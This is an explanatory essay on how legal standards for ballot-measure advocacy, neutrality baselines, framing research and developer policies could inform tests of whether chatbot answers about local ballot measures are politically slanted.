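US tax law lets charities take sides on ballot measures because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats this as lobbying, not as intervention in an election (Nonprofit VOTE, 2013). But the law limits how much many charities may spend on lobbying and taxes private foundations that spend money on it, so the IRS needs a way to tell lobbying from education.

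Treasury Regulation 56.4911-2, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, defines when a message about a ballot measure counts as lobbying. Ordinarily, a message to the public about a bill counts only if it refers to specific legislation, reflects a view on it and encourages people to take action, such as contacting a legislator. For a ballot measure, the voters are the legislature, so a message to them counts if it refers to the measure and "reflects a view" on it, even without a call to action.

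This standard covers implied advocacy much more readily than the express advocacy tests do. *Parks v. Comm'r* (2015), a U.S. Tax Court case, concerned radio advertisements that a private foundation paid for in Oregon between 1997 and 2000. Two of them criticised "administrative rules" shortly before voters decided on Measure 65, which would have given the legislature more power to review such rules. One described a couple who had turned scrubland into a horse farm, but officials stopped them from building a farmhouse. Neither advertisement mentioned Measure 65 or asked for a vote. Both ended by saying listeners would hear much more about the rules "in the weeks to come".

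The court held that a message can refer to a measure without naming it if the message uses terms widely connected with the measure or describes the measure's content or effect. The official explanation of Measure 65 had repeatedly used the term "administrative rules". The advertisements also reflected a view, because each described an unjustified rule, which strongly suggested that more oversight was desirable. Under this reasoning, a charity could be lobbying if its chatbot answered a question about Measure K with a story about a nurse stranded at a bus stop.

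A message that reflects a view may still qualify for an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". Despite the name, the analysis may argue for a conclusion, as long as it gives "a sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to form their own opinion. In one of the regulation's examples, a report that sets out the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides can qualify even if it concludes that they need prompt regulation. In another, a "fact sheet" does not qualify because it cites experiments that support proposed restrictions on pesticides but omits those with contrary results.

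The regulation allows a media series to be balanced as a whole. An organisation may broadcast one television programme for the restrictions and another against them within six months, in similar periods of prime time. But it loses the exception if it shows the favourable programme at 8:00 on a Thursday evening and the other at 7:00 on a Sunday morning. Oregon has a stricter rule for small mailers, since each one must be impartial by itself as well as together with the rest. The difference affects how to test a chatbot. Suppose its first answer gives only the case for Measure K, and the case against comes when the user asks a follow-up question. The conversation may be balanced, but users who stop after the first answer get only one side.

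### What counts as a full and fair account

The government has had trouble defining "full and fair exposition", a phrase from an older rule about which organisations are "educational" and can therefore qualify for tax exemption. In *Big Mama Rag v. United States* (1980, text available from Justia), a feminist organisation that published a monthly newspaper challenged the IRS's refusal to exempt it. A federal appeals court found the definition unconstitutionally vague. According to the IRS, the court noted that the agency's guidelines merely repeated the regulation's "conclusory terms". Under such a vague standard, an official who disliked a newspaper's politics could easily find its account of the facts incomplete.

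The IRS responded with what it called the methodology test, which considers how an organisation argues for its position and not what the position is. It presented the test in *National Alliance v. United States* (1983), an appeals court case also published by Justia. The IRS (1986) then issued the test as Revenue Procedure 86-43. Any of four factors suggests that a presentation is not educational:

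1. Viewpoints "unsupported by facts" make up a significant portion of the communications.
2. The facts offered in support of a viewpoint are distorted.
3. The presentation makes substantial use of "inflammatory and disparaging terms" and relies more on strong feelings than on objective evaluation.
4. The approach does not aim to help the audience understand, because it ignores their background or training in the subject.

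In Parks, the Tax Court applied the test to each radio advertisement separately. Two supported Measure 61, which would have set minimum prison sentences for certain crimes. They said that people had predicted an earlier sentencing measure would cost billions, "But, it didn't". The official estimate for Measure 61 included 4,300 new prison beds and $470 million for construction and start-up by 2006. The court found that the advertisements distorted the facts by omitting the public estimates and trying to discredit them.

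An advertisement supporting Measure 8, a limit on state spending, fared better. It claimed that over ten years the state's income had grown by more than 130%, while private pay had grown by less than 50%. The court thought this was "near-explicit support" for a spending limit. The IRS argued that the comparison was misleading, citing a newspaper article which reported that the personal income figure was adjusted for population and the state figure was not. After adjusting for population, inflation and a shift in school funding, the newspaper found that state spending had grown by 4% per person and income by 18%.

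The court was not persuaded that the advertisement distorted the facts. It trusted Oregon's official explanations of measures because committees with members from both sides had written them, but it regarded the newspaper article as advocacy. It said the IRS might have raised "a close question" with better evidence. The advertisement therefore counted as educational even though it reflected a view. An AI grader that looks for distortion will also need a trustworthy account of the facts to compare an answer with, and a news story about the measure may itself be slanted.

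The methodology test is more specific than "full and fair", but Reed (2017) argues that it is still too vague. He says that whether an organisation presents opposing viewpoints has become a fifth factor, beyond the four the IRS published. If so, a writer could follow the published list and still fail the test. The Tax Court was more tolerant of vagueness in Parks, at least about when a message refers to a measure. It held that a looser standard of clarity applies because tax exemption is a form of subsidy, not a right to speak free of punishment.

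If two graders are asked whether an answer is "full and fair," they may disagree because they expect different facts in it. More specific questions, such as whether the answer includes the household cost or supports its claims with facts, leave less room for the graders' politics to affect the score. They don't remove the problem entirely, because someone still has to choose the questions.

### The European rules

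The European Union has recently adopted two laws that mention referendums. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in most respects since 10 October 2025. It covers messages by or for political actors, and other messages that are both likely and designed to influence a vote. In either case, the message must normally be paid for, produced in-house or part of a political campaign. To decide whether a message is designed to influence a vote, authorities must consider its content, language, sponsor, timing, audience and purpose. This approach is closer to California's "style, tenor and timing" test than to a list of forbidden words. The regulation mainly requires transparency, such as labels that identify an advertisement and its sponsor. It does not require the advertisement to be balanced.

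The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems instead of messages. Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

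Both laws depend heavily on purpose, so a campaign chatbot built to win votes for a referendum proposal would plainly raise questions under them. A general-purpose chatbot that gives a slanted answer by accident probably would not, because nobody designed the answer to influence the vote or intended the system to do so.

### Whom the rules bind

None of these rules clearly applies to an ordinary answer from a commercial chatbot, if no campaign paid for it and no public body or charity provides it. California's disclosure rules apply to people and groups that spend money on political messages. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot spends money to produce answers, but it would be a stretch to count each answer about Measure K as campaign spending. The limits in Colorado's statute, Oregon's guidance and Stanson apply to governments and the people who work for them, and the tax rules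 apply to charities and foundations.

The answer changes when one of these organisations provides the chatbot. Suppose Measure K's county put one on its election website. In California, the county would pay for the answers with public money, so Stanson and Vargas would be relevant. In Oregon, employees who write or approve material for an official website are always acting in their official capacity, and an employee who approves a contractor's biased text is liable for it. But nobody approves each answer a chatbot writes, and the manual does not settle whether approving the chatbot makes an employee responsible for what it later writes.

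A charity could face a similar problem if it offered voters a chatbot that answers questions about ballot measures. An answer that reflected a view on Measure K might count as lobbying unless it gave a full and fair account. The IRS would also have to decide whether to judge each answer separately or the service as a whole.

A test for implied advocacy in commercial chatbots is therefore a research standard, not a check on whether their makers obey the law. A company can adopt parts of these rules voluntarily, and a researcher can use the parts that are easiest to observe without claiming that a low score indicates a legal violation.

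### Signs to look for in an answer

The table turns the rules into features that a grader could look for in an answer about Measure K.

| Feature of the text | Where the law recognises it | Example for Measure K |
|---|---|---|
| Words that urge a vote | California's disclosure rules; Oregon Secretary of State | "Support Measure K" |
| Alarmed, inflammatory or disparaging language | Supreme Court of California; IRS | "Our buses are in a state of emergency" |
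| A word that minimises the cost | Oregon Secretary of State | "It would cost only 30 cents a day" |
| Wording that assumes the result | Oregon Secretary of State | "Measure K will bring more buses" |
| No cost to the individual taxpayer | Oregon Secretary of State | The answer gives the $60 million in revenue but not the $110 |
| Only one outcome described | Oregon Secretary of State | The answer describes bus service if the measure passes, but not if it fails |
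| Arguments or evidence from one side only | Colorado's statute; tax regulation in the eCFR | The answer gives the case for more buses and omits the agency's unspent reserves |
| A conclusion about the measure | Colorado's statute | "On balance, the benefits outweigh the cost" |
| Opinions without supporting facts | IRS; tax regulation in the eCFR | "Measure K is the fairest way to pay for buses" |
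| Distorted facts, including distortion by omission | IRS; U.S. Tax Court | "Past warnings about bus taxes proved wrong", with no mention of the official cost estimate |
| A story or complaint that implies a verdict | U.S. Tax Court | The answer describes a nurse stranded by a late bus, then mentions the coming vote |

A study should not simply add the features together. Colorado disqualifies a factual summary that contains a conclusion, but the tax regulation allows a conclusion if the account of the facts is full and fair. Oregon would reject "Measure K will bring more buses", although many people write "will" about a proposal out of habit. A distorted cost estimate is a more serious fault, and one such distortion in an answer may mislead voters more than three careless verbs. Recording each feature separately lets readers of a study apply their own standard.

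A grader must also record which side each feature favours. An answer that calls a tax "only $110", which favours yes, but also describes it in alarmed terms, which favours no, might not lean either way overall. Courts and officials rarely had to weigh opposing features, because the cities and foundations in their cases usually favoured one side throughout.

No rule in the table specifically covers an answer that gives both sides' arguments but expresses doubt about only one side's. The Tax Court might call such an answer distorted if it left out a doubt about an important fact, and a California judge might find that it was not a fair presentation. Either would first have to decide how much doubt each claim deserved.

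## What a neutral answer would be

Critics who call an answer slanted are comparing it with a baseline, which they often don't state. Two graders can agree on what an answer about Measure K says and still disagree about whether it is slanted, because one expected equal space for both sides and the other expected better-supported claims to get more. Most of the possible baselines give sensible results on an ordinary measure, so choosing between them requires testing them on difficult ones.

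### Equal space for both sides

The simplest baseline gives the yes side and the no side the same number of words or arguments. It assumes that a measure has two sides and that the writer should not decide which deserves more attention. A computer can check it, which is useful to anyone scoring thousands of answers. Anthropic has adopted a broader version. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says the company trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". A model that defended one position at length and gave the other a single sentence would score poorly.

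An answer can give both sides similar length and still favor one. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy. The sample uses 54 words for the case in favor and 64 for the case against. But it describes most of the benefits with "can" (higher taxes "can generate significant revenue") and the harms with the weaker "may" or "could". OpenAI presented this answer as balanced, and perhaps it is, but word counts alone can't show that.

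Whether a division is even also depends on how one counts the sides. Suppose Measure R would cap yearly rent increases at 8%. A tenants' union supports it, landlords oppose any cap, and a second tenants' group opposes the measure because it would stop the county from adopting a lower cap later. In a 300-word answer, an even split between yes and no gives the union 150 words and each opposing group 75. An even split among the three groups gives 200 words to reasons for voting no. The yes-or-no split matches the two choices on the ballot, but it can serve tenants badly if the second group's objection shrinks to a clause and "no" comes to look like the landlords' position. Researchers who use this baseline should decide how to count sides before they read any answers.

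### Weight in proportion to the evidence

False balance means presenting two claims as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose Measure L would ban cell towers within 500 yards of a school, and its supporters mainly argue that towers give children cancer. Decades of research have found no good evidence that radio waves cause cancer at the levels found near such towers. An answer that gave one paragraph to the cancer claim and an equally confident paragraph to the case against it would satisfy the equal-space baseline but mislead the voter.

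One remedy is to weight claims by how well the evidence supports them. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to give the strongest arguments for each position and to "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". It also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. But acceptance and evidence can conflict. If half the county believes that towers cause cancer, the claim would get a good deal of space based on acceptance but very little based on evidence, and OpenAI's sentence gives no rule for that case.

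This baseline assumes that evidence can settle the dispute, but for many measures it can settle only part of it. A voter who accepts that the towers are safe may still think that parents should have a say in what gets built beside a school. On Measure K, an analyst can estimate the $110 household cost but cannot calculate how to weigh shorter bus waits against the burden on poorer households. A writer who gives one of these values less space because "the evidence" is against it is presenting a political judgement as a factual one.

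OpenAI drew a similar distinction in the 2025 text. Its models were to emphasise the best-supported position on factual questions and give context without taking a stance on most moral questions. Ballot measures usually raise both kinds of question, so a grader has to break an answer into claims, check the factual ones against the evidence, and avoid ranking the values. The grading can still be biased. For example, economists disagree about the effects of rent caps, and graders may trust the economists who share their politics.

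A true fact that helps only one side is easier to handle under this baseline than under equal space. Suppose a state auditor found that Measure K's bus agency bought only 12 of the 40 buses it had promised to buy with its last tax. The finding favours the no side, but it belongs in the answer because it bears directly on whether the agency will keep its new promise. Leaving it out would make the answer less informative, and adding a weaker fact for the yes side just to balance it would be artificial. Whether the chatbot treats such facts fairly is a separate question, which depends on whether it would also have mentioned an audit that found the agency had bought all 40 buses. Checking that would take more than one answer, such as a set about similar measures, some with good audits and some with bad.

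### The official voter guide

A researcher can treat the official voter guide as the reference and count departures from it as slant, which avoids having to judge the evidence independently. The case for this baseline is that governments write these guides to explain measures to voters, often under a legal duty of impartiality, and that every grader can use the same text. The U.S. Tax Court relied on Oregon's official explanations in *Parks* partly because members of both sides had written them.

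That reason doesn't hold in California, where the elected Attorney General writes the titles of state propositions. Suppose Measure M would let the county lease a tenth of its parkland to developers and spend the rent on upkeep, and its official title is "Parkland Protection and Improvement". A chatbot that repeats the title is faithful to the guide but favors the yes side. It would describe the measure better if it departed from the title and wrote "Measure M would allow private development on some county parkland, with the rent going to maintenance".

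A guide also goes to the printer weeks before the vote, so it can't include an audit published in October. For these reasons, a score based on the guide measures how closely an answer follows an official text, and a researcher should describe it that way. The guide is more useful as a source of facts an answer should contain, such as a tax's cost and duration. A researcher should first check the title against the measure's legal text.

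### The ideological Turing test

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011. A person passes it by stating an opposing view so well that its believers take them for one of their own. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) adopts this as an aim for Claude, which should be able to describe each side's views "in ways that side would recognize and support".

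A researcher testing an answer on Measure K would mix a chatbot's paragraph in favour of the tax with paragraphs by real supporters, then ask other supporters which ones their own side wrote. The chatbot's paragraph passes if they pick it out no more often than chance. Opponents judge the case against in the same way. The premise, which seems right, is that people know their own case better than an outside grader does. This makes the test good at catching an answer that gives one side a weak version of its argument. The test also works for Measure R, because each of the three camps can judge its own paragraph.

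However, supporters can recognise a false argument as their own. A vivid paragraph about childhood cancer would probably satisfy supporters of Measure L, and a chatbot that satisfied every camp might repeat every camp's mistakes. The test also conflicts with another of Anthropic's aims, which is to use neutral terms. Opponents of an inheritance tax may recognise their case most readily when it contains the phrase "death tax", which supporters of the tax would call loaded. An answer can attribute the phrase to the opponents, but then it reads less like something an opponent wrote.

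An answer can pass the test for both sides and still be uneven as a whole, because the chatbot could put a one-sided summary above two excellent paragraphs. The test applies most directly when a voter asks for each side's best case, rather than only what Measure K does.

### Readers of both parties

Under a fifth baseline, an answer is neutral if readers of both parties judge it fair. This relies on the public's judgment instead of an expert's. Its premise is that the fairness of political information depends at least partly on whether the people who use it can accept it.

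The largest study of this kind is *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), by Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford. They put questions on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. They then showed anonymised answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of political slant, about 18 per person.

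*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The models of xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased output, had the second largest. Respondents' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

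The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers were more ambivalent and more often used words such as "balance", "complex" and "careful". Respondents found them less biased and of higher quality. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the drop in perceived left-leaning bias was especially clear among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

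The Democrats' ratings are the most convincing part of the study. Partisans often see even-handed coverage as hostile to their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect alone would have led Democrats to see a lean to the right, but they agreed with Republicans that the lean was to the left. That is good evidence that many of these answers did favour the left, though it doesn't show how large the lean was.

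Respondents were often judging a different kind of text from an explanation of a ballot measure. For example, when asked whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition and left out victims' families and the possibility of deterrence. That answer takes a stance and is also slanted, and the ratings can't separate the two. The models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released many newer ones.

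Hall told Harrison that an answer users find neutral may be wrong, and that a correct answer may not seem neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this mismatch explains their results, because their topics mostly involved trade-offs between values and because members of both parties and independents saw slant. They still advise companies and policymakers to treat perceived slant as one criterion among several. Their argument would be weaker for Measure L, where a factual claim is central, because a supporter who believes that towers cause cancer might well call an accurate answer biased.

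Readers also can't object to the absence of something they have never heard of. Most Americans know the main arguments about the death penalty, but few residents would know that their bus agency had failed an audit. Ratings of perceived slant are therefore likely to miss omissions on obscure local measures, where voters most need help. This also makes the success of the neutrality instruction hard to interpret. A chatbot could seem fairer by adding "this is a complex issue that deserves careful consideration" to its answer about Measure K while still leaving out the audit.

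Adding ambivalence to an answer may also help one side. Harrison notes that a neutral stance could inadvertently reinforce the status quo. On most measures, a no vote keeps the current law, so an answer that makes every effect sound uncertain gives a cautious voter a reason to vote no. The study didn't measure votes, so it can't show whether this happens.

### What developers and the US government ask for

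Developers combine several of these baselines. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI barred its models from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", directly or indirectly. The spec's examples of steering included "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" and refusing to engage with controversial topics. This covers implied advocacy better than a ban on the words "vote yes" would. But the word "agenda" raises the problem of intent again, since a model with no agenda can still produce a slanted answer.

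The norm was also a default that outside developers could change for their own products. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised in *Our approach to the Model Spec* never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec with a version organised around five values, one of which is human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old.

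Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 edition), which sets out how Claude should behave, draws more on the baseline of readers' judgement. Anthropic wants people of all political leanings to regard Claude as fair and trustworthy, and "rightly" so, which means that a reputation for fairness is not enough if the answers don't deserve it. Anthropic also asks Claude to be accurate, use neutral terminology and, on request, make the best case for most viewpoints. Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. This condition gives a reasonable result for Measure L, because the cancer claim doesn't need equal treatment as science but the disagreement about local control does need both sides. As with OpenAI's rules, businesses that build on Claude can change the default, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice.

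In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It sought to limit federal purchases to AI models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December. The order dealt with procurement, so it didn't regulate what commercial chatbots may tell voters, but a company that sells to the government may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

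The order has an obvious weakness as a baseline for ballot measures. Brookings points out that the order's broad account of ideological bias includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Supporters of a measure to restore affirmative action in a state's universities would very likely cite systemic racism, and an answer that left the concept out would fail the ideological Turing test. A list of suspect ideas drawn from one side does not help a grader tell whether an answer is reporting an argument or endorsing it. Hall complained more broadly in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's effort did not yet offer guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

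### Testing for slant without a neutral point

Some political scientists think the search for a baseline is a mistake. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, start from statistics, where bias is the difference between an estimate and the truth. Political bias would then be a deviation from neutrality, but they argue that neutrality "is not well-defined", so political bias can't be either. They prefer to measure ideology, meaning the pattern of positions a model expresses, on the same scale as the positions of legislators, judges and voters.

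The objection is strong against anyone who treats the political centre as neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and the centre varies between countries and decades. But for a study of ballot measures, replacing bias with ideology means studying a different question. The positions a model expresses when told to vote on a bill show its stance, but not whether its explanation of Measure K leaves out the audit.

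A researcher can compare two answers without knowing what a perfect one would look like. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and uses paired prompts, requests that differ only in political direction. A researcher could ask a model for the best case for Measure K and then the best case against it. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs for yes and a few bullet points for no, it has treated the two requests unequally.

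A symmetry test assumes that the two requests deserve the same treatment. On Measure L they don't, at least on the cancer claim, because a model could make the evidence in its two essays look equally strong only by exaggerating one side's or understating the other's. The researcher must also decide which features should match. Anthropic observes that almost no model would pass if words such as "although" had to appear at the same point in both answers, while a test of length alone would miss persuasive wording. The researcher has to defend these choices, but arguing that two requests are alike in the ways that matter is easier than writing an ideal answer that everyone accepts.

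Testing a chatbot with a mirrored measure is closer to a voter's request for an explanation than asking it to argue a side. The researcher describes Measure K as a new tax in one conversation, and in another as an existing tax that a measure would repeal, so that "yes" means the opposite. Some differences between the answers are legitimate, since ending a bus service is not the same as never starting one. But the tax rate, the household cost and the audit are equally relevant in both versions. If the answers regularly mention the audit when it counts against a yes vote and omit it when it counts in favour, they lean towards no.

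## Framing and the order of arguments

Comparing a chatbot's answers about mirrored measures can show that the answers lean, but not which parts of the text produce the lean. It may come from the framing of an answer or the order of its arguments. Framing means choosing words, or which considerations to stress, so that readers more easily reach one interpretation of a measure.

### Two kinds of framing

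Researchers distinguish equivalency framing, which describes the same fact in different words, from emphasis framing, which stresses some considerations over others. Both differ from factual error and from open opinion, as these invented sentences about Measure K show.

| | Favours yes | Favours no |
|---|---|---|
| Different words for the same fact | "It would cost a typical household about 30 cents a day." | "It would cost a typical household about $1,100 over ten years." |
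| Stress on different considerations | "It would pay for more frequent buses." | "It would fall more heavily on poorer households." |
| Error | "It would cost a typical household about $11 a year." | "It would cost a typical household about $1,100 a year." |
| Open opinion | "The cost is a small price for better buses." | "The cost is too high for what riders would get." |

The two cost figures in the top row both come from the official estimate of $110 a year, so accepting one means accepting the other. The two sentences in the row on stress are logically independent, and an answer has room for both. It becomes one-sided when it develops one and drops or shortens the other. A grader can catch the errors by checking the official analysis, and readers can recognise the opinions as somebody's judgement and discount them. Framing is harder for readers to notice because it can slant an answer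 without a false statement or a stated opinion.

Real disputes over ballot language usually mix the two kinds. California's Proposition 39 first had a title about "additional voter identification and citizenship verification requirements". Attorney General Rob Bonta changed this to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification", according to *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), an article critical of Bonta in the conservative Daily Signal. Requiring identification and prohibiting people from voting without it are nearly the same rule. But the new phrase also omits the citizenship checks and emphasizes the people who could lose their vote.

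Critics accused Bonta of using politically charged language, CBS News reported in *California attorney general criticized for changing wording of voter ID ballot measure*. Bonta's office denied misleading voters, according to *Lawsuit over voter ID initiative language is a California tradition* (Trevellyan, 2026). A Sacramento judge sided with Bonta in August 2026, and the Yes on 39 campaign appealed.

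### How much ballot wording changes votes

Political scientists have tested ballot wording by randomly giving survey respondents different descriptions of a measure and asking how they would vote. These experiments measure persuasive effect, not slant, but they help researchers decide which features of a text to count.

In 2015, Craig Burnett, a political scientist at Florida Atlantic University, and a co-author published one of the best-known experiments on ballot wording. They surveyed about 6,100 Americans on same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, two issues on which they expected opinions to be hard to shift. "Simple changes to the text had significant impacts," Burnett told Lucas, but the effect was much smaller among respondents who also saw which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers put a link to the measure's full text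 directly below the summary, and only 6% of respondents opened it.

Jeff Hastings and Damon Cann of Utah State University showed 828 people a question on same-sex marriage under one of two titles. About 39% voted yes under "Eliminate the Right of Same-Sex Couples to Marry", compared with just over 50% under "Protect Marriage", according to *State ballot questions and the power of wording* from The Journalist's Resource. The difference was large enough to change the result of a vote, but few people switched sides. The titles mostly affected whether people voted or abstained, and had little or no effect on people with a college education. The titles were also unusually different, since one describes what the measure does and the other describes only a purpose its supporters claim for it.

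Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. In *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, Barber, Gordon and colleagues tested five policies affecting the rights of minority groups and found that people's preference for the status quo could shift the vote by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the wording. The effects were largest among the least informed. Ted Rossier tested two ballot questions in *Voter experience and ballot language framing effects*. Changing the wording sharply reduced support for one, but the result for the other was inconclusive. According to Lucas, experienced voters were no more resistant than inexperienced ones, so voting often does not seem to protect people the way knowing about the measure does.

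Before the November 2010 election, a court ordered changes to the ballot language for California's Propositions 22 and 23. Because of an administrative failure, Fresno County kept the old language while the rest of the state used the new. In *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015) used this difference to estimate how the wording affected votes. They concluded that wording matters for measures that get little attention, such as Proposition 22, which concerned the allocation of tax revenue. They found no statistically significant effect for Proposition 23, a heavily contested attempt to overturn the state's global warming law.

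This pattern suggests that a chatbot's framing would matter least on famous measures and most on obscure local ones, where voters have heard little from either campaign. The size of the effect is harder to generalize from ballot titles to chatbots. A ballot title is a few words long and may be all that a voter reads, but a chatbot's answer usually has space for both sides' arguments, which may weaken the effect of any one phrase.

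### A 38-point difference

The largest gap comes from California's Proposition 58, which voters passed in 2016 by 74% to 26%. It repealed key parts of Proposition 227, a 1998 measure that had largely ended bilingual education in the state's public schools. The official label began with "English proficiency" and did not mention the repeal.

In *Politics and the English Language in California*, Citrin, Levy and Wong gave registered voters either the official label for Proposition 58 or a description of the measure as a repeal. With the label, 68% supported it and 13% opposed it. With the description, 30% supported it and 49% opposed it. In a third group, which read the description and an argument from each side, 38% supported it and 42% opposed it. When the researchers repeated the comparison near the end of the campaign, support was 69% with the label and 46% with the description and arguments.

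The 38-point difference should not be attributed entirely to word choice, because the two texts contained different facts. The description mentioned the 1998 law and the plan to repeal part of it. It also included the fact that students could take some classes in their native language throughout high school, an option that only 16% to 22% of voters preferred in the same series of polls. The experiment therefore shows how much it matters when a short text omits a central fact, but the description is not a neutral baseline either, because it stressed one of the measure's least popular effects.

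An earlier survey of 2,056 voters by Citrin and colleagues tests the effect of emphasis more cleanly. Every respondent read about a proposal to repeal the 1998 law, then one argument for repeal and one for keeping the law, each either economic or cultural. The table shows the percentage who favoured repeal.

| Argument for repeal | Against "English is necessary to get good jobs" | Against "Preserve a common American culture" |
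|---|---|---|
| Speaking several languages is valuable in a global economy | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| Students should maintain their own culture and language | 20.9% | 20.5% |

Replacing the cultural argument for repeal with the economic one added 13 points when the opposing argument was cultural, but only about 3 when the opposing argument was economic. So an argument's effect depends partly on the opposing argument. Counting arguments would miss an answer that gives one argument for each side but favours one side by choosing a strong argument for it and a weak one for the other.

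### The affirmative action votes

Political campaigns have argued over the wording of affirmative action measures for decades. Affirmative action policies consider characteristics such as race or sex to increase opportunities for disadvantaged groups. California voters banned many such policies in 1996 by passing Proposition 209, which prohibited "preferential treatment". A year later, campaigners in Houston collected signatures for a measure with similar language, but the city council changed the question. Houstonians instead voted on whether to "end the use of affirmative action for women and minorities", according to Reason's *Houston Has Some Problems*. The measure lost by 54% to 46%.

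Comparing Houston's vote with California's doesn't isolate the effect of wording, though Houston is often used as an example in arguments about it. *Efforts to Dismantle Affirmative Action Will Roll On, Slowly*, in The Christian Science Monitor, points out that California's governor supported Proposition 209, while Houston's popular mayor campaigned against the city's measure. The two electorates also differed.

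In 2020, California voters rejected Proposition 16, which would have repealed the 1996 ban. Its ballot summary said it would let government policies consider race, sex, colour, ethnicity or national origin "in order to address diversity". Both sides found the summary unfair. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought it hurt the yes side because voters might not have realised that a yes vote supported affirmative action. Opponents complained that it hid the measure's main effect, which they described as "granting race- and gender-based preferences", according to the National Association of Scholars' *Surprise! Americans Oppose Discrimination*. Both sides wanted the summary to name the policy, but in different terms. A chatbot can avoid choosing between those terms by describing what an agency or university would be allowed to do, then reporting what each side calls it.

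### Which side comes first

The order of an answer can favour a side. One side's arguments may come first, one side may get the last word, and the measure's cost may appear in the opening sentence or near the end. If an answer has only two blocks of arguments, the side that goes second also gets the last word, so a researcher can't separate the effect of going first from the effect of having the last word. A closing sentence makes this possible because it can give the last word to the side that went first. For example, an answer about a transit measure might put the opponents' case second but end with "Still, riders have waited years for better service."

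Psychologists call an advantage for the first argument a primacy effect and an advantage for the last a recency effect. In a 1959 experiment, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell presented people with the edited transcript of a civil trial, with each side's case in a separate block. When people got both blocks together and judged the case a week later, the first side had an advantage. When the blocks were a week apart and people judged the case straight after the second, the second side had an advantage. With the other timings, order made little difference.

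A chatbot normally presents both sides together. If Miller and Campbell's results apply, order would have little effect on a voter who marks a ballot immediately after reading, but the first side might have an advantage with someone who votes a week later. This is only a hypothesis, because a short answer about a sales tax is very different from a trial. Citrin and colleagues sensibly randomised the order of the two arguments in their surveys but did not report whether order affected support.

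Order could also matter because some people stop reading before the end. A voter who reads only the first two sentences of an answer about Measure K may learn about the buses but not the $110, even though the full answer includes both.

Evidence suggests that a measure's position on the ballot has little or no effect on whether voters approve it. Across 240 Texas propositions between 1986 and 2015, the correlation between ballot position and approval was −0.01, and there was no robust evidence of an effect across 242 California propositions. These results do not show whether the order of arguments within an explanation matters.

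### Measuring the choice of words

The easiest way to measure wording is to count loaded terms. A researcher can build the list from words in the campaigns' material that one side uses much more often than the other. Suppose the yes campaign for Measure K, a proposed tax, uses "investment" 40 times per 10,000 words and the no campaign uses it 4 times. A chatbot that regularly calls the tax an "investment" in its own voice has adopted the yes side's language. The researcher has to exclude attributed uses, since "Opponents call the tax a bailout" reports the opponents' view.

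In 2013, Marta Recasens, Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Dan Jurafsky collected edits that Wikipedia's volunteers had made to remove bias from articles, so each sentence came with a version that an editor considered more neutral. They found two broad kinds of biased language. The first frames a subject through praise, intensifiers or one side's vocabulary. The second affects how true a claim seems. For example, "The agency revealed that routes are overcrowded" treats the overcrowding as a fact, while replacing "revealed" with "said" leaves it open.

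The researchers then trained a statistical model to find the word responsible for the bias in a sentence. People picked the word that the editor had changed in well under half of cases, and the model did almost as well. An automatic score like this is better for comparing thousands of answers than for judging whether one sentence is biased. It also depends on Wikipedia editors' idea of neutrality, and it would probably miss "30 cents a day", which contains no loaded word.

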